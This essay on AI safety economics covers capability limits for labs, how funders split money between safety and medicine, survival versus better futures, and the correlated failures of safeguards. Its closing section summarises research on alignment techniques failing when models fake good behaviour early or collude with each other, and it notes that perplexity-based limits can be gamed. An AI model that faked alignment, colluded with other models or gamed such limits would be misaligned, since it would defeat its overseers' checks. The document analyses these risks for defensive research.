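On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed a kind of speed limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that under their plan, labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. A binding limit would remove the fast option from the example until the safeguards were ready. Both developers would then expect 45, with a risk of 10 percent. If nobody enforced the limit, each would still gain 11 by breaking it.

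Enforcement requires a measure of capability, and Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. His reply doesn't change the payoffs, but it identifies a serious problem with the proposal, since a developer that could meet the limit on paper while building a more capable model would still get 70 percent of the market.

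A limit also restrains only the developers who accept it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that President Trump at first rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Suppose one developer in the example is American and accepts the limit, but its Chinese rival refuses. The risk still falls from 30 to 20 percent, but the American developer's expected earnings fall from 35 to 24. The loss would be smaller if the American developer had a long lead, because it could then slow down for a while and still finish first.

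## Should a funder spread money over risks and benefits or back only the best option?

Donors have no market share to lose, so they can pay for safety work that developers racing each other neglect. They can also pay for medicines, or for help to people whom AI might leave behind. The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving Your All*, a 1997 article in Slate, that a small donor who cares about results should give only to one cause. He is right about small donors, but a large foundation's gifts can use up the best opportunities, so it usually has good reason to split its money.

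### Why a small donor should choose one cause

Landsburg contrasts giving with investing. Someone who has put their savings into one company has good reason to buy something else next, because their wealth now depends on that company. But giving $100 to a hunger charity barely reduces world hunger, so if hunger was the best cause for the first $100, it is still the best cause for the second. A donor who then switches to cancer research has either changed their mind or wants something besides results, such as the satisfaction of having helped with both.

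The mathematics is short. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the marginal returns per dollar of two causes, and let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the donor's gifts. The good done is approximately

*r*₁ × *g*₁ + *r*₂ × *g*₂.

The total return on a fixed gift is largest when all of it goes to the cause with the higher return. This holds even when the donor is unsure which cause is better, because they can use their best estimate of each return.

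The approximation holds only while the gift is too small to change the returns.

### When a gift is large enough to change the returns

Suppose *x* million dollars spent on AI safety does 20√*x* units of good, and *y* million spent on medicine for poor countries does 10√*y*. The marginal returns per million are 10/√*x* and 5/√*y*. If other donors have already given $64 million to safety and $9 million to medicine, the next million would do about 1.25 units of good in safety and 1.67 in medicine.

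A donor with $1,000 should give it all to medicine, even though safety work does more good in total. The gift lowers the marginal return in medicine by less than 0.01%.

Suppose a foundation has $27 million. Its first $7 million should also go to medicine, which lowers the marginal return there to 1.25, the same as in safety. The foundation then does best by dividing the remaining $20 million so that the two returns stay equal, which here means giving safety four dollars in every five. In total, it gives $16 million to safety and $11 million to medicine.

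| How the foundation divides $27 million | Good it adds |
|---|---|
| All to medicine | 30.0 |
| All to safety | 30.8 |
| Half to each | 33.5 |
| $16 million to safety, $11 million to medicine | 33.6 |

An even split does almost as well as the best split, so a foundation with returns like these loses little by getting the proportions slightly wrong. It loses much more by backing only one option.

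Small donors who follow the same advice can together give as much as a large funder. If 10,000 people each gave $1,000 to medicine because the same website ranked it first, they would give $10 million, which is more than the $7 million at which safety becomes equally good. Each donor should therefore compare the returns that will remain after everyone else has given.

### Splitting out of caution or moral doubt

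The foundation in this example splits its money even though it is neither averse to risk nor unsure of its values. A risk-averse funder might split even if each extra dollar did as much good as the last. Suppose each million dollars saves 1,100 lives if project A works and 1,000 if project B works, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of working. Putting $10 million into A saves 5,500 lives on average, with a 50 percent chance of saving nobody. Splitting the money evenly saves 5,250 on average and cuts the chance of saving nobody to 25 percent.

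The funder saves 250 fewer lives on average in order to be surer of having achieved something. Greaves and colleagues' objection to this kind of caution applies here.

Moral uncertainty isn't by itself a reason to split money between options. Suppose a million dollars spent on health does 10 units of good on any moral view, while the same million spent on preventing extinction does 4 units if only people alive now count and 1,000 if all future people count. A funder who averages over the two views, and gives the view that all future people count more than a 0.6 percent chance of being right, should put all the money into preventing extinction until returns there fall a long way.

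Many people find it hard to accept that a view they think is almost certainly false should determine how they spend their whole budget. One alternative is to treat each moral view as a party with a claim on some of the money, and ask what division the parties would agree to. This bargain splits the budget in a way that needn't maximise any single measure of good.

### Giving each worldview a share

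Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that the foundation should put substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. By a worldview he meant a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, for example that animals matter nearly as much as people, or that the distant future matters most.

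His case rests partly on expected value. If the worldviews are about equally plausible and returns fall quickly within each, spreading the money does the most good. He also appealed to fairness. If people with different worldviews had to make an agreement before learning which of them would control the money, they would probably agree to share, because each would lose more by getting nothing than they would gain by getting everything. Spreading the money also helps a foundation keep experienced staff in several fields, so it can move money quickly if its views change and advise more kinds of donors.

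The practical advantages of spreading money are real but could justify only modest spending outside the best cause. The fairness argument could justify much more, but only if a funder should honour a hypothetical agreement.

Fixed shares also have a technical flaw, which the researcher Nuño Sempere pointed out in 2023. Suppose a foundation gives $50 million each to safety and medicine every year, nobody else gives, and the returns are those in the example above. In the second year, safety work becomes half as productive. Over both years the foundation gets 212.1 units of good from safety and 141.4 from medicine. If it had given safety $58 million in the first year and $41 million in the second, with the rest going to medicine, it would have got 216.3 units from safety and 141.6 from medicine, which is better by the standards of both worldviews.

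The foundation could fix this by allowing trades between worldviews, so that the safety budget borrows from the medicine budget in a year when safety money does more good. But it would need to forecast returns and compare them from year to year, which is much of the work that fixed shares were supposed to avoid. The shares also depend on how the foundation counts worldviews. If each worldview gets an equal share, splitting concern for the future into two worldviews raises its share from a half to two-thirds.

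Staff at Coefficient Giving also disagree on this question. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains a grant to health programmes chosen by GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by strong evidence. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, saw some extra value in these grants because they balance the foundation's riskier bets on research and policy. His colleague Otis Reid thought the comparison of returns already included any such benefit.

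Reid's position is more consistent for a funder that trusts its estimates. Berger's makes more sense if those estimates might all be wrong in the same direction, because a trial showing that a treatment saves children doesn't depend on the foundation's judgement about politics or AI.

### Do markets leave only the risks to donors?

Amodei gave a different reason for concentrating on risks when he explained why Anthropic had talked more about AI's dangers than its benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about what AI could achieve, he argued that market forces drive AI development and will deliver many of its benefits unless the risks prevent that. He considered the risks much less settled, so deliberate effort could do more to change them.

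This argument is about marginal returns. Suppose investors had already put $400 million into the medicine in the earlier example because they expected to sell it. The medicine's marginal return would be 0.25, a fifth of the return in safety. Donors would need to add more than $1.5 billion to safety before the next dollar did as much good in medicine as in safety.

US private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 500 times what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety, which gives the argument some support. But that ratio describes money already spent, and Amodei's conclusion also requires that more safety money would achieve something.

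Markets also neglect some benefits. Companies develop what people can pay for, and many of the people who most need help have little money. Amodei wrote only of "many" benefits, and later in the essay he was less confident that AI would reduce poverty than that it would cure diseases. He thought companies and governments in rich countries would have to make a deliberate effort to include poor countries.

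In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical case but neither a majority of voters nor a clear market behind them. He said this is partly why his foundation funds global health. He also called AI safety infrastructure a public good that donors can pay for before governments are ready to regulate. So the same reasoning supports work on risks and on some benefits.

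Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, recalls that public investment brought electricity to communities that the market had left behind (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*). AI could follow the same pattern. A model that explains a diagnosis or a legal notice is most useful where doctors and lawyers are scarce, but a company may earn little revenue there.

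Companies also supply too little of the knowledge that their rivals could use for free. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) notes that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to fund them. For example, about 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, and most of what their developers learned stays in private files. The foundation is supporting CTD Commons, a project that will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs.

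Markets also pay for some safety. Customers want models that don't leak their data or delete their files. Large companies can afford to defend their own networks, so Zaremba plans to concentrate cybersecurity money on important organisations with fewer resources.

Amodei's argument is a convincing reason not to fund things that customers will buy anyway. It counts strongly against donating to general capability research, and less strongly against funding a drug for a disease common in rich countries. But it isn't a reason to prefer safety research to vaccines for children whose parents can't pay.

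### Coefficient Giving compares returns, with difficulty

Coefficient Giving puts a lot of money into both reducing AI's risks and pursuing its benefits. It raised its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In the letter, CEO Berger describes the foundation's usual rule as equalising marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them.

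The increase in safety grants fits that rule because the returns had changed. More capable models made it easier to run useful safety experiments. Researchers had once lacked promising directions, but by early 2025 they mainly lacked money and people. The foundation responded with a detailed call for proposals and a faster approval process.

Berger also notes that the rule for placing the next dollar can miss organisations that don't exist yet. Many of the foundation's best grants went to organisations that didn't exist until its staff recruited a founder or helped set them up. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year.

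Splitting money too early can do harm when returns to funding rise before they fall. If two new organisations each need $1 million before they can do anything useful, a funder with $1 million should back only one.

In July 2026 the foundation raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. That is about half of the $2 billion that Smith reports the foundation is on track to give away this year. In December 2025 the foundation had expected GiveWell's share to be a little over 10 percent.

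Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives several reasons for the increase, chiefly that the foundation expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from its largest funder, Good Ventures, and from others. The best opportunities will be harder to find once that money arrives, so a dollar should do more good now. Spending early also gives charities time to hire staff and expand before then. The foundation admits that the expected money may never come, since much of it depends on the value of very volatile assets.

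AI was a secondary reason to spend a fixed sum for global health sooner. If people manage transformative AI safely, it could make the world so much richer that fewer people need this kind of help later. If AI causes extinction, money saved for later would help nobody. Expecting powerful AI soon can therefore favour faster spending on bed nets as well as on safety, but it doesn't determine how to divide a budget between them.

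The jump in GiveWell's share doesn't require any change in the foundation's values. The foundation lowered the standard for its global health and wellbeing grants from a year of healthy life for every $50 to one for every $100. GiveWell's programmes, such as vaccination campaigns, can use a lot of money before their returns fall much. When the required return drops, many more of them qualify, so GiveWell's share rises much faster than that of research or advocacy.

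Equalising returns also requires a common unit of good, and even two health funders struggle to agree on one. In 2025, Coefficient Giving compared its estimates with GiveWell's on a sample of grants. Its estimates were about 11 percent higher than GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but about three times as high for Coefficient Giving's riskier grants. Coefficient Giving gave the two teams' views equal weight and used a revised estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health. Together, these changes made GiveWell's programmes look 44 percent better than before.

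Comparing bed nets with AI safety is much harder still, but the $100 standard gives a benchmark. At that price, $1 billion buys 10 million years of healthy life. The 8 billion people alive today have roughly 40 years left each, or 320 billion years in total. Spending $1 billion on AI safety therefore does as much good as the last $1 billion spent on health if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points.

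By Jones's figures, the US government could justify spending $100 billion for the same reduction, so a donor who can save lives cheaply abroad should require about 100 times as much risk reduction per dollar as the government would. The donor should require less if the long-run value of survival also counts. To meet the 100-fold standard, the $157 million of technical safety grants would have to cut the risk by about 0.0005 points. That seems achievable for well-chosen work, but nobody has measured the grants' effect.

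### How the OpenAI Foundation has divided its money

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money to divide. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience but did not say when it would spend the money (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). This commitment is almost 14 times what the main philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A funder this large could hardly back only the best option for long, because it would soon fully fund the best projects.

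In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that, as a first step, the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Only part of this counts towards the $25 billion.

The life sciences money announced so far goes to two programmes, one for Alzheimer's and one for public data. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer’s* describes grants to six research institutions for new data, drug design and other possible routes to treatment. The public data programme includes $40 million for a cancer centre in North Carolina to help make personalised cancer vaccines more effective (ABC7, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026).

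The jobs programme covers measuring AI's effects on the economy, supporting workers who lose out, and finding ways to share the gains. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, say they are especially interested in making AI work for the people existing systems serve worst. The community money goes to US nonprofits, including 163 that received grants in October, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes another $9.5 million that completed an earlier round.

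| Area | Amount announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research | over $100 million |
| Public health data | over $125 million |
| AI resilience | over $130 million |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| Community nonprofits | $59.5 million |

The $25 billion commitment covers two areas, life sciences and resilience. Life sciences has so far received at least $225 million and resilience $130 million, together about 1.4 percent of the commitment. But Zaremba counts economic effects as part of the wider resilience agenda, although the foundation runs them as a separate programme. Including the jobs money raises the resilience total to $380 million, which is more than the life sciences figure.

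Neither figure shows how much the foundation spends on preventing an existential catastrophe. The resilience programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, and the June announcement of the $130 million gave no breakdown by area. Research on how chatbots affect teenagers may be well worth funding, but it does little to prevent extinction.

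The list is also incomplete. In December the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had already paid out several hundred million. The amounts in the table add up to about $665 million, including some money set aside for grants still to be chosen.

Even $1 billion a year is small beside the foundation's wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation's budget therefore depends on the price of AI shares. It gave away only about $41 million in 2025. It is still hiring, so it can't sensibly spend tens of billions at once, and starting with several programmes will help it learn which ones can use more money.

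Taylor presents benefits and risks as two parts of one mission, which is a reason to fund both but doesn't settle how to divide the money. By Amodei's argument, the Alzheimer's programme is the hardest to justify, because a company that found an effective drug would have millions of paying customers. The case is stronger where the grants produce data that any researcher can use. Companies undersupply both the public health data and protection against engineered pandemics, so the foundation should expand whichever would do more good with the next million dollars.

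## Is it better to raise the chance of survival or the value of what follows?

A funder who compares safety research with medicine is mostly weighing benefits that arrive within decades. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future chooses instead between making humanity more likely to survive and making the future better if it does. Bostrom's rule for such people is "maxipok", which means maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome, defined as any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

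Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, examines the rule's assumptions. The rule suits longtermists who care equally about everyone, whenever they live. It also needs one of two premises. The first is that possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, with very little in between. The second is that events short of an existential catastrophe have no lasting effect.

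MacAskill and Assadi reject both premises and give an example in which the rule goes wrong. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered viruses from 1 percent to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a free future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Anyone who followed maxipok would still support the government, even though it would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent.

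A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises the paper, replies that Bostrom himself called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. The commenter argues that one bad result can't refute a rule of thumb, and that critics need to show that people would do better with another one. That is fair, but the example does identify a danger in the rule, which is that it can favour giving someone permanent power in exchange for safety.

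### Two factors multiplied together

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, offers a simple model for comparing the two kinds of work:

expected value of the future = *S* × *F*.

*S* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. *F* is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

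In their main example, *S* is 80 percent and *F* is 10 percent, so the future is worth 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising *F* to 100 percent without changing the risk would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

The ratio depends heavily on both inputs:

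| *S* | *F* | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.25 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, and puts *S* at 20 percent, should therefore see much less difference between the two problems. Raising *S* offers the larger possible gain only when *S* is below *F*.

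Nobody can remove all risk or perfect the future, so small changes matter more in practice. The gain from a small change is approximately

*F* × (change in *S*) + *S* × (change in *F*).

In the main example, one more percentage point of survival is worth 0.001 and one more point of *F* is worth 0.008. If *S* were 20 percent, a point of *F* would be worth only 0.002. Raising either factor makes each point of the other worth more. If *F* doubled to 20 percent, each point of survival would be worth twice as much, because survival would lead to a better future.

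MacAskill and Trammell conclude that a mixture of both kinds of work is best. The case for splitting the money depends on returns that fall as spending rises, as it does between safety and medicine. Multiplying the two factors doesn't justify a mixture by itself. If a percentage point of either factor always cost the same, a funder starting with survival at 80 percent and *F* at 10 percent should spend everything on *F* until it also reached 80 percent.

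They present their other estimates as guesses. They think there is about 100 times as much to gain from improving *F* as from raising the chance of survival, and that work on *F* is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Taken literally, these figures would make work on *F* 10 to 1,000 times better than work on survival. They conclude more modestly that it is at least comparable, which is wiser because the figures have little support.

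### Would survivors build a good future anyway?

If survival almost guaranteed a near-best future, *F* would be high and Bostrom's rule would be a good guide. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a near-best future is a narrow target. For instance, people could end war and poverty and still be badly wrong about how to treat digital minds.

One reason for optimism is that very rich people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their wealth. MacAskill and Assadi reply that such people might sincerely pursue the wrong moral ideas. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as when many people each want to be the richest. A permanent dictator might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

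These are good reasons to doubt that *F* is close to 100 percent, but they don't show that it is close to 10 percent. That depends on how much better the best futures are than a wonderful one, such as a future in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, at peace and with nature restored. If that future is worth only 1 percent of the best feasible one, then a 2 percent chance of the best future and a 98 percent chance of extinction has a higher expected value than the wonderful future for certain. Most people would refuse that gamble, and they could reasonably take their refusal as evidence that the wonderful future has much of the value of the best one. If so, *F* might be 50 percent or more.

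MacAskill and Assadi answer that if there is a ceiling on how good a future can be, there is no matching floor on how bad it can be. Ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. A very small chance of suffering on a vast scale could then outweigh everything good about survival. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who believes in a ceiling, but like Pettigrew's argument about risk aversion, it supports preventing terrible futures more than perfecting good ones. (The two-factor model assumes that *F* is positive, so that survival is worth having.)

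In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse accepts that a future with a very low score could still be far better than today's world. He also says the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one. He hopes that aiming for the best future and making steady improvements will usually require similar actions.

### Will anything besides extinction last?

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) hesitates to move effort away from extinction, mainly because extinction is permanent while most attempts to shape the distant future fail within a few generations. She thinks, though, that she may have focused on extinction too much in the past.

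MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance of an event by 2100 that prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-run value of civilisation at more than 50 percent. The first figure is so low partly because it leaves out AI takeover. An AI that disempowered humanity could still spread through space, so he counts takeover as a question of who guides the future. The second figure includes events that nobody could predict or steer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a grant to improve the future is 50 times as likely to matter as one to prevent a catastrophe.

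A decision made this century could last in at least two ways. An AI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups and check that its goals hadn't changed. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to settle space might also keep their territory and values indefinitely.

Both mechanisms are plausible but uncertain. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that even an AI with fixed goals would keep learning, and that this could change how it understood those goals. The commenter also thinks that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, leaving little that anyone could influence beyond survival.

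In the example where *S* is 80 percent and *F* is 10 percent, an extra point of *F* is worth eight times as much as an extra point of *S*. If the gain in *S* is sure to last, the gain in *F* needs more than a one-in-eight chance of lasting to be the better choice. A chance that high seems possible for rules about who controls the first superintelligent AI, but unlikely for most laws.

### Worlds that need saving

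In the model, *S* and *F* are separate, but a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely cases. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and *F* is 19 percent. In a badly run world, the risk is 38 percent and *F* is 1 percent. The average risk is still 20 percent, and the average *F* is still 10 percent.

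Someone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95 percent chance of being in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth on average only 1.9 percent of the best one, not 10 percent. Removing all the risk then adds 0.0038 instead of 0.02, and perfecting the future adds about 185 times as much as removing the risk.

This point is strong if poor government is the main cause of catastrophe risk, but much weaker if the main cause is a technical problem that even a well-run world would struggle to solve. MacAskill and Trammell also mention that the link could run in the other direction, because if computing power can do far more than people now get from it, AI takeover is more likely but the best futures are also better.

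The boundary between the two factors is also blurred. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) counts an outcome as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover or a permanent tyranny that left a future worth 5 percent would therefore lower *F*. People who call either one an existential catastrophe would count work to prevent it as work on survival. Part of the dispute is about labels, so a funder should compare projects rather than the two categories.

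### Is there anything useful to do?

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view. A country can stockpile protective equipment alone, and a company can pay for safety research alone, but rules for owning resources in space or for the rights of AI systems usually need many governments to agree. Few people are demanding such rules, and some may oppose them out of self-interest. Much of the work might also come too late to affect the first superintelligent AI, or become obsolete when later AI systems can do it better.

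Survival is easier to agree on. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. This is probably the best practical argument for Bostrom's rule, because it holds even if possible futures vary continuously in value.

MacAskill and Trammell reply that work on AI takeover once looked just as hopeless, when there was almost nowhere to do it. Researchers made progress by studying early versions of the problem and could do the same here, for example by working out what values current AI models should have or who should own the minerals in asteroids. That record justifies paying for exploratory research, but not yet moving most of a safety budget into it.

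Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power is the most promising case. It could improve the long-run future and would also protect people alive now. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated that the communities most concerned with this problem and AI safety devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety.

### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much the long run should count at all. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he argues that people who think extinction is likely should often value preventing it less. Suppose every century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

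*v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, this is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can expect to survive for less time afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk started at 20 percent per century.

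Prevention becomes far more valuable if the danger is temporary. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk starts at 20 percent per century and then falls permanently. The gains are in centuries of human life.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
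| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

He compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of death every day. The one who must get through a weekend should do almost anything to survive it, while the one who must get through a year will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon pass. He argues that hopes of humanity growing wiser are vague, and that new safety technologies can bring new dangers. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, which is a large gap for anyone applying his argument to AI.

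*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, focuses on this gap. It argues that superintelligence is mainly a step risk and might suppress other threats if people survive its arrival. The critique puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent.

Even a 5 percent chance of lasting safety makes prevention much more valuable. If there is a 5 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century after this one, and it otherwise stays at 20 percent, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 10 centuries, a hundred times the original figure. With a 0.5 percent chance, it is worth about 1.1 centuries. Thorstad is right that a high risk today doesn't by itself make prevention enormously valuable, but his argument is much weaker against someone who gives lasting safety even a modest chance. The 5 percent figure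 is only its author's subjective judgement.

Thorstad's argument also does little to settle the choice between *S* and *F*. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can now change the risk in later centuries, so a high later risk shrinks the value of both kinds of work in the same proportion. It makes both less valuable relative to benefits that people can enjoy soon.

### Where medicine and growth fit

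MacAskill and Trammell leave out everything of value that happens before 2100 because they think the far future matters much more. A cancer drug that saved ten million people would have no value in their model unless it also changed *S* or *F*. The 36-fold ratio is no reason to prefer improving the long-run future to curing cancer, because it isn't a comparison of the two.

Counting people alive now would also strengthen the case for survival relative to *F*. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them on average, while raising *F* by a point might help none of them. MacAskill accepts that special duties to the present generation generally favour work on survival. On a person-affecting view, most of the value of raising *F* disappears, and the main alternatives to preventing extinction are medicine and growth.

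## Does spreading safety work over many methods lower the risk?

Many researchers recommend spreading safety work over several methods, for two reasons. A developer can run several safeguards at once, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. A funder can pay for several lines of research because nobody knows which will work. Variety lowers the risk in both cases, but often by much less than the number of methods suggests, because methods that look different can fail for the same reason.

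### How much a third safeguard adds

Suppose a developer runs three safeguards, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard.

Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose a fifth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables all of them. That shared cause strikes 2 percent of the time, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons 8 percent of the time. With *n* safeguards, the chance that all fail is approximately

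0.02 + 0.08^*n*.

| Number of safeguards | Failures independent | A fifth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% | 10% |

If the safeguards share a fifth of their failures, the second lowers the risk by more than 7 percentage points and the third by only 0.6. If each took one unit in the 100-unit example, the second would be worth adding but the third would not. Even ten of these safeguards together leave twice the risk of a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time.

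Reducing the shared cause of failure lowers the risk more than adding a fourth safeguard does. If only a tenth of failures were shared, three safeguards would leave a risk of about 1.1 percent, compared with 2 percent for four safeguards with the shared cause unchanged.

A less reliable safeguard can also be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the developer already has two of the safeguards above. Adding a third like them would leave a risk of 2.05 percent, while adding one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would leave 1.3 percent. The unrelated safeguard would still be the better choice if it failed three times in four.

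A long list of safety measures isn't always a set of backups, though. Some plans need every part to work. The forum post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues that Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends on at least eight conditions and fails if any one of them does. If each condition independently has a 90 percent chance of holding, all eight hold only 43 percent of the time. An equally good second route around each condition would raise that to 92 percent. (In a plan like this a shared cause helps, because conditions that stand or fall together are more likely all to hold.)

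### Which techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI models behave well:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses ratings from another model, which follows principles that people wrote.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a stronger model, in the hope that the pupil does better than its teacher.
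- In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.
- Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that goes with, say, honesty, and adjusts it.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain things and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

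They then judged whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. In the table, "yes" means the technique might fail. A question mark means they were unsure, or their summary is inconsistent with their discussion.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Iterated amplification | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay much for safety | No | No | No | ? | Yes | No | Yes |
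| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No |
| Models collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No | ? |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
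| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all cheap, but all three might fail under the same five conditions. A developer who used all of them would therefore have much less protection than three independent methods would give. Adding representation engineering, which Dung and Mai also describe as low-cost, leaves only two conditions under which all four methods might fail. Either the AI starts faking good behaviour early, or its good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations.

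Debate and representation engineering make an even better pair because they share only the last condition. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on whether debate can become part of ordinary training, which they had not seen anyone demonstrate in a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but commercial laboratories are unlikely to accept the cost, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects develop them instead.

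They advise that funders should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the existing ones, even if it fails more often. The example of the cruder safeguard shows why this can be right. They add that developers should proceed more cautiously if the available techniques turn out to share most of their weaknesses.

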